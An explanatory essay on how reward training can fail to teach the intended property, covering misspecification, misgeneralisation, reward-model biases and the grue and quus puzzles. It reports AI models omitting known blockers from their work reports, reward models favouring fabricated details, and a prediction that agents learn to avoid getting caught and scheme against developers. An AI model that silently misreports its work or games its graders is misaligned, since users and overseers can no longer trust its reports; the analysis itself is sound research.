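# Whether a model rewarded for a property has learned the cases that the property covers

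## Properties, instances and what training supplies

Developers of AI models shape behaviour partly by reward. They choose a property that they want responses to have, such as honesty or helpfulness, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores individual responses for it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The property covers an unlimited number of cases, but the grader scores only a finite number of them. A developer who has rewarded honest answers in a hundred thousand conversations therefore still has to find out which cases the model has learned to treat as calling for honesty.

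Suppose a developer wants a model that "admits when it could not do the task". All the training tasks are programming jobs, and the failures are obvious because the program crashes or a test fails. The model earns reward when its closing report mentions the failure and loses reward when it doesn't. By the end of training, it reports nearly every such failure. Then a user asks it to summarise a year's sales from four quarterly files, but the third file is missing. The model writes a fluent summary from the other three without mentioning the missing file.

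That example is invented, but *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a real case of the pattern. The two new models scored about the same as an earlier one, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether they behave as intended. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's longer safety document on the same models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page headed "Blocker Deception".

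The finding has at least two plausible causes. The grader may have seen only finished work and scored smooth reports above candid ones, or it may have scored every case correctly while the models learned a narrower habit, such as reporting crashes. A model might also fail to notice that a file is missing, but that looks unlikely here, because OpenAI's own summary of the result, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles". OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the models can evidently report a blocker. But an instruction can correct a bad habit whether a faulty reward or faulty learning produced it, so both main explanations remain possible.

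### Rules and the cases they cover

In logic, the extension of a class is everything that belongs to it, and its intension is the rule that picks out those members. The psychologist Linda B. Smith illustrates the terms with the triangle in *Emerging Ideas About Categories*. Its extension is all possible triangles, and its intension might be "closed figure having three sides".

Two different rules can have the same extension, meaning that they cover the same cases. In plane geometry, "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" state different conditions but pick out exactly the same figures. If someone sorted paper triangles into two piles using one of these rules, an observer could not tell from the piles which rule it was. A trained model's behaviour likewise gives direct evidence about which cases it treats alike, but an observer has to infer the rule behind the behaviour.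 Smith describes a similar distinction in psychology, where the extension is the data (the sortings that people make) and the intension is the mental structure that a theorist proposes to explain them.

The specification is the wording that states what the model should do, which in the developer's case is "admits when it could not do the task". The property is the feature those words name, and an instance is a particular case that has the property. For a model, a case consists of a situation and a response to it, and whether the case has the property depends on both. For example, the response "The tests still fail" is an instance of admitting failure if the tests do fail, but a false report if they pass.

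Everyday words are harder to define than "triangle". Smith recounts how psychologists in the 1960s tried to explain categories by lists of necessary and sufficient features, but nobody managed to find the defining features of "dog", "cow" or "game". People also reliably rate some members of a category as better examples than others (a robin is a better bird than a penguin), which a strict list of conditions would not predict. "Could not do the task" also has unclear cases. If the missing file held one day's sales out of 365, some of the people who wrote the specification might say that the model had done the task. Treating the property as a set with a sharp boundary is therefore an idealisation, but it is harmless when the cases under discussion are clear, as with a summary of the year that omits a quarter without saying so.

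### From the specification to the changed model

Most of the specification's content can be lost in the steps between writing it and training the model. The developer first turns it into a grading procedure, which may be instructions for human raters, a program that checks the output, or a prompt for another model that scores it. The model then attempts tasks and the grader scores the attempts, and this kind of training conveys the property only through those scored attempts.

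The last step, reinforcement learning, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for possible responses. The model produces a response y in a situation x, and the grader returns a score r. In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm shifts the weights by an amount proportional to (r − b) ∇ log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that response, ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction of change that would raise it fastest, and b is a baseline, usually the average score for such attempts. This makes a response more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a change made after a failed test can also alter how it handles a missing file.

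That formula does not contain the words "admits when it could not do the task". The update depends on a number, so any two specifications that lead to the same numbers lead to the same update. (Developers can also show the model the specification's text, but that is a separate channel.) *Reward Function Design*, an online essay on reinforcement learning, points out that most reward functions depend only on externally visible behaviour, and that under such a function a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. The essay also predicts that a capable agent will end up motivated to avoid getting caught, and will eventually scheme against its developers. That is a much bigger claim, and it rests on argument about systems that nobody has built yet. But even if the prediction is wrong, a model whose grader penalises only the lies it catches cannot tell from the scores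 alone whether it is supposed to avoid lying or avoid getting caught.

Another weak point in the chain is that the grader scores only what the model tries. If no training task had a missing input, no score ever depended on whether the model reported one, however good the grader would have been at spotting the omission.

### Three sets and two gaps

We can write a case as a pair (x, y), where x is the whole situation, including the instructions, files and tools available to the model, and y is a response. We need to distinguish three sets of these pairs.

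- S is the intended extension: all the pairs that the specification's authors would, on reflection, count as having the property.
- G is the rewarded extension: all the pairs that the reward process would in fact mark as having it.
- M is the learned extension: all the pairs that the trained model treats as having it, as shown by what it does.

The silent sales summary is a pair outside S. If the grader reads only the finished text and would mark it as a complete and candid report, the pair is inside G. If the model offers it as a full account of its work, that is evidence the pair is inside M.

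A model gives one response at a time, but a request may have many acceptable answers, so a response the model did not give may still be in M. A tester can learn more by offering the model several candidate reports to choose from. Models also vary from run to run, so "treats as having the property" has to mean something like "does so on most runs". Instructions are part of x, so they need no special handling. When OpenAI adds a line to the Codex prompt and omissions become less frequent, the model faces a different situation, and its behaviour there belongs to different pairs.

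A mismatch between S and G is reward misspecification. The grader may reward a response that the authors would reject, as with the silent summary, or mark down one that they would want, for instance by scoring "the third file is missing" as an unfinished job. Reward models, which developers train on human judgements to do the scoring, have systematic biases of both kinds.

A mismatch between G and M is a fault in what the model learned from the reward. The best-known form is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. The standard example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to where the coin usually was. *Reward Function Design* calls roughly these two faults "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment", and warns that the field defines such terms in several conflicting ways.

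The essay's account of the second fault concerns actor-critic learning systems, in which the agent picks its plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is. Training moves the estimate towards the true reward in the situations that come up. In other situations the two differ, and the reward can correct the estimate only after the agent has acted. The essay's clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but they act on their learned values, which rate it poorly. Most people would call that a good outcome, so a gap between G and M is not always bad for whoever cares about S.

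To find out which gap accounts for the omission, a developer can run the original grader on the summary that doesn't mention the missing file. If the grader marks it down, the reward was right about that case and the fault lies between G and M. If the grader approves it, the reward was wrong about that case, but this does not show that the reward caused the omission. G includes pairs that the grader would approve but never saw in training, and those pairs cannot have changed the weights. The developer would also have to search the training record for similar cases that did earn reward. People outside the company have neither the grader nor the training record, so they cannot run either check on OpenAI's result.

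### How far agreement in training reaches

Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 training cases, each a pair that S, G and M each either contain or leave out. The people who wrote the specification find that the grader got 30 of the cases wrong, so S and G disagree on 30. The trained model departs from the grader on 10, so G and M disagree on 10. The number of cases on which the model departs from what the specification's writers meant depends on how many of those 10 are among the 30.

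With only two possible verdicts, a model that departs from a mistaken grader lands on the right answer. If k of the model's 10 departures fall on the grader's 30 mistakes, those k cases drop out of both lists, and S and M disagree on

(30 − k) + (10 − k) = 40 − 2k cases.

Since k can be anything from 0 to 10, the disagreement is between 20 and 40 cases, or 2 to 4 per cent. If the departures were unrelated to the grader's mistakes, the expected value of k would be about 0.3 (10 departures, each with a 3 per cent chance of hitting a mistake), and the disagreement would be close to 40 cases. It would be near 20 only if the model had learned the intended meaning despite the grader's mistakes.

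A model that copied the grader perfectly would disagree with the authors on 30 cases, while a model that departed from the grader only where the grader was wrong would disagree on 20. More training towards the same reward can therefore move a model away from the specification. *Reward Function Design* warns of a strong version of this, in which training fits an agent's motivations to the reward so closely that the agent exploits the reward's errors. The essay considers the simplest form of the obvious remedy, stopping training early, too crude to work.

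The developer's usual measurements show none of this. The training score, which compares M with G, is 99 per cent. Somebody would have to recheck the graded cases by hand to find the grader's 30 mistakes.

Now let the model go into use, and suppose that 80 per cent of the later cases resemble the training cases, with the same rate of disagreement, while 20 per cent are of a new kind, such as jobs in which an input is missing and nothing crashes. Suppose the model gets every one of the new cases wrong. Overall disagreement between S and M is then

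The low end is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 100% = 21.6%, and the high end is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 100% = 23.2%.

At worst, the model gets every new case wrong, but it may well carry the right behaviour over to some or all of them. If q is the share of new cases, e the disagreement rate on familiar cases and u the disagreement rate on new ones, the total disagreement rate is (1 − q)e + qu. We can estimate e from the training cases, but u could still be anything from 0 to 1. With q at 20 per cent, every row below is consistent with the same training record.

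| Share of new cases the model gets wrong (u) | Total if e is 2% | Total if e is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| 100% | 21.6% | 23.2% |

A better training record barely helps. Even if the grader were flawless and the model matched it on every case, e would be zero and the bottom row would still show 20 per cent. Another million programming jobs would make the estimate of e more precise but would not restrict u. The standard statistical guarantees that extend a training result to later cases assume that those cases are drawn at random from the same source as the training cases, which amounts to assuming that q is zero.

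Putting a limit on u requires either trials on cases of the new kind or an independent reason to think that the model sorts them as the authors would. The developer with the sales files had neither. Every failure in training had shown up as a crash or a failed test, and the 99 per cent score covered only failures of that kind.

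## When the reward tracks something other than the named property

In at least one case, OpenAI ran its grader on the suspicious outputs and found the reward at fault. Its models had started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the outputs with creature words higher scores.

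The developers wanted a playful, enthusiastic mentor and had unknowingly built a reward that gave extra credit for goblins. That is reward misspecification, the mismatch between S and G. (Faulty learning played a part too, since the habit spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where that reward never applied.)

Goblins are easy to count, but a mismatch between the reward and the named property is harder to spot when the property is honesty or helpfulness. This is because the reward then usually depends on human judgements, and it isn't obvious what those judgements express.

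### What a preference label expresses

Raters usually see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The resulting preference label could be a measurement of the property, a report of what the rater believed, or a message to the learner. Suppose two models summarise a year's sales from four quarterly files, the third of which is missing. The first model mentions the missing file, while the second silently skips that quarter. A rater who has not seen the files picks the second summary because it reads more smoothly. That label is wrong as a measurement of candour, but it is an accurate report of the rater's belief that the second model had found all four files. If the second model later starts to write "some figures may be incomplete", a rater might reward that vague line to encourage candour, without thinking that it admits much.

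Labels measure a property only if raters understand it in the same way and have a settled view of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that these conditions often fail when the question involves values. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train on such labels. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Other raters have a stable view, but of a different property. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will give the same answer twice, so a consistency check won't find the problem.

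Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining raters were not necessarily right about harm, but a majority label that a developer treats as ground truth can depend on which raters were included.

Whether a label that departs from S counts as an error also depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers rarely state their reason. If raters stand in for the designers, the designers should overrule any label they disagree with. If raters provide evidence, for example about what most people find offensive, a surprising label gives the designers reason to reconsider. It may change what they would say on reflection, and therefore change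 S. Coyne also allows that a representative group of raters could have some authority to decide how a system behaves, in which case a gap between S and G might be the designers' mistake.

The idea of a label as a message has experimental support. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The participants watched 24 single moves on a small grid and gave feedback on each, from a mild shock to a few treats.

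The experiment looked for positive reward cycles, in which a learner can return to where it started with a net gain in reward. Suppose a teacher gives a dog a treat for every step towards the house and barely punishes steps back. A dog that takes treats to mean "correct" will go to the house, but one that wants as many treats as possible will walk back and forth on the path forever. Teachers who think of treats as incentives should therefore avoid such cycles, but 36 of the 39 participants created at least one. A six-step loop up the path and back through the garden to the start earned an average net reward of 1.20, where the largest single reward was 1.

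In a later experiment, 180 people trained learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. They taught the whole task to algorithms designed to infer the intended behaviour. Algorithms that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but often collected treats there without entering the house. The participants did not reduce the treats for these algorithms any more than for the others.

The evidence for communication is good but not entirely consistent. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis predicted. Teachers also reduced their treats as a dog kept performing well, and after a week of perfect days the total reward for the six-step loop was no longer detectably above zero.

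The training algorithm described earlier treats every score as a quantity to increase. If a rater scores a half-right response well to mean "you're getting warmer", the algorithm still makes that response more likely. People have less opportunity to give this kind of feedback when comparing two finished answers than when training a dog step by step, so the problem is probably worst where they score a model's intermediate steps.

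### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People cannot grade millions of attempts, so developers fit a reward model to a smaller set of their comparisons. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response A a score r(A) and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 80 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores and does not include the reasons for the choices. If raters split 60 to 40, the best-fitting difference is about 0.41, whether they all found the two responses nearly equal or 60 per cent wanted information and 40 per cent wanted sympathy.

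Now suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons for helpfulness. In every pair, one response answers one more of the user's questions than the other. It is also 100 words longer, because answering a question takes words. The raters pick the fuller response 80 times. Let the reward model be

r = aH + bL,

where H is the number of questions answered and L is the length in hundreds of words. The fuller response always leads by a + b, so the best fit is a + b = 1.39. The comparisons cannot determine a and b separately.

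The reward model then scores a new pair. The short response answers two questions in 100 words, and the long one answers one question in 400. The short response's score minus the long one's is a − 3b.

| Weight on questions answered (a) | Weight on length (b) | Predicted preference for the fuller response in training | Predicted preference for the short, better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
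| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 20% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 1.5% |

All three rows fit the training comparisons equally well, but even the middle row, which divides the credit evenly, gets the new pair badly wrong. The error arose when the developer fitted the scores, not when the raters made their judgments. A reward model is itself a trained model, and its learned extension becomes the rewarded extension for any model it grades.

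Adding comparisons between responses of equal length would fix this. If the raters again chose the fuller response 80 per cent of the time, the best fit would be a = 1.39 and b = 0. But the developer would first have to suspect that the reward was tracking length, which is the best-known problem of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not they help.

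### Unintended features in real reward models

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models favour the features that developers want and the ones they don't. They used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Only the later version had been trained on this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo tagged the responses for two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward, holding the prompt and the other features fixed.

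Training on the dataset mostly moved the scores in the right direction. Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points under the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 under the later one. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model scored the response that people preferred above the other in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 57 per cent for the earlier one. In the remaining 26 per cent, it scored the rejected response higher. The earlier model had ranked some of these pairs as people did, and they made up 8 per cent of all pairs.

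The calculation behind the 26 per cent figure treats every human label as correct, so the figure doesn't give the size of the gap between S and G. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 per cent of the pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models ranked as people did, but on only 34 per cent of those that both ranked the other way. Some of the human labels in this second group were probably mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models might also share a bias, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

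Revel and colleagues got cleaner evidence from a smaller test, in which another language model rewrote a random 1 per cent of the pairs, changing the style but preserving the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell by three percentage points, and positive tone was the only feature with a significant effect. When the rewrite made the preferred response less positive, the odds of a new misranking rose by 13 per cent, so positive tone evidently raised the reward by itself.

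These reward models were small, and the researchers could find only the biases on their list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined a stronger one, Skywork-V2-8B, which topped a leading reward model benchmark at the time, and had a language model propose possible biases. They counted an attribute as a bias if adding it to a response raised the reward on average and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it more often than not.

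A language model first looked for attributes that were more common in high-scoring responses. Another model made minimal rewrites that added each attribute, the researchers' program kept the most promising attributes, and a language model proposed variations on them for the next round. Three different models did the rewriting for the final tests, which made it less likely that the effect came from how one model rewrites. The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidates in seven of them. Ten of the candidates passed both tests on unseen prompts.

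The reward model often favoured responses with three spaces between words. The search found this preference almost by luck. One sampled response about politics contained a typo, which led to the candidate attribute "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". That attribute lowered the reward, but two rounds later a variation on it, extra spacing between words, raised the reward. The researchers then checked the other topics and found the same preference in most of the conversational ones.

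Another finding concerns honesty. One candidate bias was towards responses that invented a quotation from an official when users asked about made-up events. In one test pair, the original response declined to confirm a newspaper's correction, and the rewrite added a denial from a fictitious editor. Wang and colleagues then wrote and tested a broader attribute, the inclusion of specific, false details about the fictitious event. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, though the judge preferred the embellished version in only about 16 per cent of comparisons.

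The spacing bias may never matter in practice because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that never tries triple spaces is never rewarded for them. Invented details are more worrying because language models produce them readily, so training could reinforce them. The study covers a single family of reward models. It also relies on a language model to judge what people would dislike, though few people would want a fake quotation in answer to a factual question.

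### When raters see only part of what happened

A reward model that predicted its raters' feedback perfectly would still reproduce the errors caused by their false beliefs. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a theoretical remedy that involves working out what the rater believed had happened and interpreting the feedback as a response to that.

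They assume that a rater values a piece of behaviour by adding up its weighted features. The feedback uses the same weights as the true value, but applies them to the features the rater believes are present rather than those actually present.

In the sales summary example, the summary has two features, clear writing (weight c) and a silent omission (weight s). The rater sees only the summary's text and gives it 2 points. Ordinary training would credit those 2 points to a summary with an omission. But if the developer knows that the rater believed nothing was missing, the feedback shows only that c = 2. The summary's true value is 2 + s, and the feedback doesn't determine s, which could be −5 or +5.

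The developer then shows the rater a similar summary next to the list of files. This time the rater notices the omission and gives −3. Since c + s = −3, s must be −5. The developer can now value every summary with this omission at −3, including those the rater would score at 2 without seeing the files.

Lang and Forré's general result has the same shape. Let E be the map from weights to feedback, Λ the map from weights to true values, and V the set of weights that the developer considers possible (formally, a linear subspace). The ambiguity that remains after all the feedback is in is

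Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Here ker E contains the changes in the weights that would leave all the feedback unchanged. Applying Λ to these changes gives their effects on the true values. The ambiguity vanishes if the actual features of every possible case are a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in the cases shown to them. Prior knowledge about the weights can also remove the ambiguity by making V smaller.

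The same reasoning applies to raters who see everything but lack expertise. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reads four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them, so the feedback is compatible with a reward that favours security holes. Feedback on a fifth piece of code, with a hole that the evaluator does notice, rules out that reward, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole.

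The calculation above requires the developer to know what the rater believed. If the rater had suspected an omission and taken off a point for it, the calculation would give the wrong weights. The developer also needs to know which features each case really has, and a developer who could reliably detect silent omissions might penalise them directly instead. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify human beliefs exactly. They show that a richer, approximate belief model can sometimes replace the true one. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but did not test this.

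### Why a small error can still produce a bad policy

Developers normally check a reward model by measuring its error on comparisons it did not train on, but they ultimately care about the policy, meaning the behaviour of the model that trains on the reward. A policy's regret is the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best achievable.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, even the worst-case regret is low. But it also proves that for any fixed level of expected error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with large regret.

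A reward model can have a low average error on test data and still lead to a policy with high regret. As a simplified example, suppose a model can answer a question honestly, which is worth 5, or fabricate an answer, which is worth 0. In the test data, 0.1 per cent of answers are fabricated. The reward model scores honest answers correctly but gives fabricated ones 10, so its average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. A policy that maximises this reward will always fabricate, and its regret is 5, the largest possible.

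For the fabricated answer to score highest, the reward model's errors on the two answers must add up to at least 5. The smallest average error that allows this is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, which occurs when all the error is on the rare answer. Any average error below 0.005 therefore guarantees the honest policy. But if only 0.01 per cent of the test answers were fabricated, the threshold would fall to 0.0005, and a reward model could give fabrications 10 points with an average error of 0.001. The threshold depends on the data, so no single target for the average error is safe for every dataset.

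The problem arises because optimisation shifts which answers the model gives. The test answers reflect the model's behaviour before it trained on this reward. Training then makes the highest-scoring answers more common. In the example, fabrications go from 0.1 per cent of the answers to nearly all of them, so the reward model's average error rises from 0.01 to nearly 10, although the reward model is unchanged. Fluri and colleagues identify this kind of shift as the main source of the mismatch between error and regret.

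Developers often try to limit the shift by penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. Under the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, fabrications rise from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent with β = 1, and to about 96 per cent with β = 0.5. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under such penalties. A very strong penalty would keep fabrications rare, but it would also block real improvements that were rare at the start.

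### Whether better graders would close the gap

Some of this evidence concerns weak graders, which developers can replace. They can also audit the new ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method of searching for biases in a reward model. The method keeps a candidate bias only if the model's ranking contradicts a human preference and experimental changes to the responses confirm that the feature affects the score. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes editing only the last step of a reward model to reduce the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

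Attempts to correct such biases have had mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the field, on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. An older model showed the familiar bias towards length. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, instead penalised wordy answers even when they were correct.

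All five models also favoured confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. This bias in a grader is a problem for a developer who wants a model to admit what it could not do.

Fein and colleagues reduced several of these biases by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracked the unwanted feature and removing it. This worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer, with little loss of overall accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular models.

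Better graders therefore narrow the gap, mainly for flaws that somebody has already identified. *BiasReducer* needs a list of attributes in advance. Automatic searches can supply one, but a person or another model still has to label the bad ones, so a flaw that the grader shares with its auditors can go undetected. A grader also can't assess information it isn't given. For the missing sales file, the most useful upgrade would probably be to give the grader a list of the files that the model received, because without it even a much stronger grader would be judging how complete the summary sounds.

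## Why finite examples fit many properties

Suppose the developer gives the grader a list of input files, and the grader now scores every response correctly. The model still trains only on programming jobs whose failures show up as crashes or failed tests. Its scores fit the properties "admits when it could not do the task" and "reports crashes and failed tests" equally well, because both give the same score on every training job. They would give different scores in the case of the missing sales file, but no training job resembled that case.

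Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rewarded record is finite.
2. Several properties agree on every case in the record and disagree elsewhere.
3. The record alone does not favour one of these properties over the others.
4. So the record alone does not show which property the model learned.

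By Bayes' rule, the training record does not favour any one of the properties that fit it over the others. The odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If both hypotheses imply the same behaviour in training, that multiplier is 1. Someone who began by thinking the broad property four times as likely as the narrow one should still think so after a million correctly reported crashes.

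### Counting the properties that fit

Suppose ten yes-no features describe every case, such as whether the program crashed and whether an input was missing. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases. Suppose also that a property can be any way of marking each case "yes" or "no". If the developer labels 24 cases, each of the other 1,000 could still be marked either way, so 2^1000 properties (about 10^301) fit the labels. *Limitations*, a section of the AI textbook at artint.info, states the general result that n examples fix n of the labels and leave the rest free.

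For any unlabelled case, exactly half of these completions mark it "yes" and half "no", so counting them gives no reason to expect either answer. The same textbook section describes a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Given any two ways of predicting the unseen labels, each does better than the other on the same number of labellings that fit the data.

Nearly all of the 2^1000 labellings are random and match no property that people have a word for, so counting them all overstates the practical problem. But the argument holds as long as two sensible candidates agree on the record, and the developer already has two that do.

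### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem remains when each candidate is a single word. He picked some future time t and defined "grue" to mean green for anything that people examine before t and blue for anything else.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after t. *Goodman's original definition of grue*, a web page that collects his exact wording, points out that no emerald has to change colour, because the definition depends on when somebody examines the emerald. Many retellings wrongly have the emeralds turning blue at t.

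*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that Goodman asked why people treat one generalisation as a reasonable conjecture and dismiss another that has the same support. The older question was whether the future will resemble the past, and Goodman accepted that nobody can justify predictions that it will.

Any feature that all the relevant training cases share can serve the same role as "examined before t". For example, the rule "report failure if something crashed or a test failed, and otherwise report success" matches candour on every programming job. It differs from candour when the third sales file is missing, because it still reports success if nothing crashed and no test failed.

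Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to dismiss the word as artificial. His example uses a companion word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which mentions the date.

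The textbook makes the same point with yes-no features. Start with x, y and z, and replace them with three new features:

- a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true.
- b is true when exactly one of x and y is true.
- c is true when exactly one of y and z is true.

Both sets of features describe the same eight cases. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" needs a large decision tree in the old features, but in the new ones it is just a. Conversely, "an odd number of a, b and c are true" is complicated in the new features but is just y in the old ones. "Choose the simplest rule" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which features to write the rules in, and a neural network's internal features need not match English words.

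### Quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar problem about what people mean by their words. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

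Every sum you have done fits this definition. The same problem arises if you say you learned a method, such as counting out 68 marbles, then 57 more, and then the whole heap, because you have counted only a limited number of heaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* recounts the sceptic's answer that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which gives the usual results only for the heaps you have met so far. If you explain counting by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

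This story can support two conclusions. The weaker is that an observer who has only the record of past sums cannot tell whether the speaker meant plus or quus. Kripke's sceptic argues for the stronger one, that no fact about the speaker settles it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows the speaker perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, and argues that none of those facts determines that they meant addition. Kripke called the apparent consequence, that nobody means anything by any word, "insane and intolerable".

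The developer's problem requires only the weaker claim. If only that claim is true, the developer lacks some evidence but can gather it. If the stronger claim were true, there would be nothing to test for. The stronger claim would also apply to the people who wrote the specification, since they too have used the words "could not do the task" only a limited number of times.

### Built-in preferences

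Every learning method prefers some rules to others, so no real learner chooses at random among 2^1000 labellings. The textbook concludes from its counting argument that learning needs such a bias, and that it works because the world is not random.

Philosophers have offered reasons to prefer plus to quus and green to grue. David Lewis thought adding is a more natural way to carry on than quadding, because quadding involves doing something different when the numbers get big. W. V. Quine argued that people evolved to find green things similar because noticing green helped their ancestors survive. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that anyone who defines their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make wrong predictions.

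Quine's argument gives us some reason to trust our own preferences, but a neural network has a different history. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) on image classifiers. Networks trained only on images altered to fool other networks still did well on ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed features that people cannot make out, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The networks had evidently been relying on real regularities that people don't see. A network may therefore easily learn a rule that no person would consider.

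A model's built-in preferences explain how it ends up with one rule, but the examples still fit many rules. To know which rule the model learned, researchers need information about the model as well as the training record. They can get some of this information by measuring the learning preferences of trained agents.

### Dispositions

A trained model's weights determine a probability for every response to any prompt it can take in. So there is a fact about how it would treat a missing file, and a developer can find out by removing a file. Since the learned extension M consists of what the model does, this answers the stronger claim for every case that someone could run.

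An appeal to dispositions does not cover cases that are too big to run. Kripke's sceptic can switch to "skaddition", which matches addition for all numbers small enough for people to have any disposition to add, and gives 5 for the rest. Simon Blackburn replied that dispositions extend beyond the cases in which they are displayed. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without any change to its nature, while a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to do the longest sums. Such a being's answers tell us little about the person. Language models have a similar limit, because each can take in only so much text at once.

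People are also disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford entry on rule-following, a speaker named Smith never carries, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what "+" means for her, then 28 is correct and she has made no mistake. Jared Warren proposes counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the speaker is clear-headed. But Smith might forget to carry even when sober and well rested. Whether her answer counts as an error depends partly on one's theory of what a mental state represents.

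The training record does not show how a model would behave in new situations, so the developer can find out only by testing the model.

### Learning in the limit

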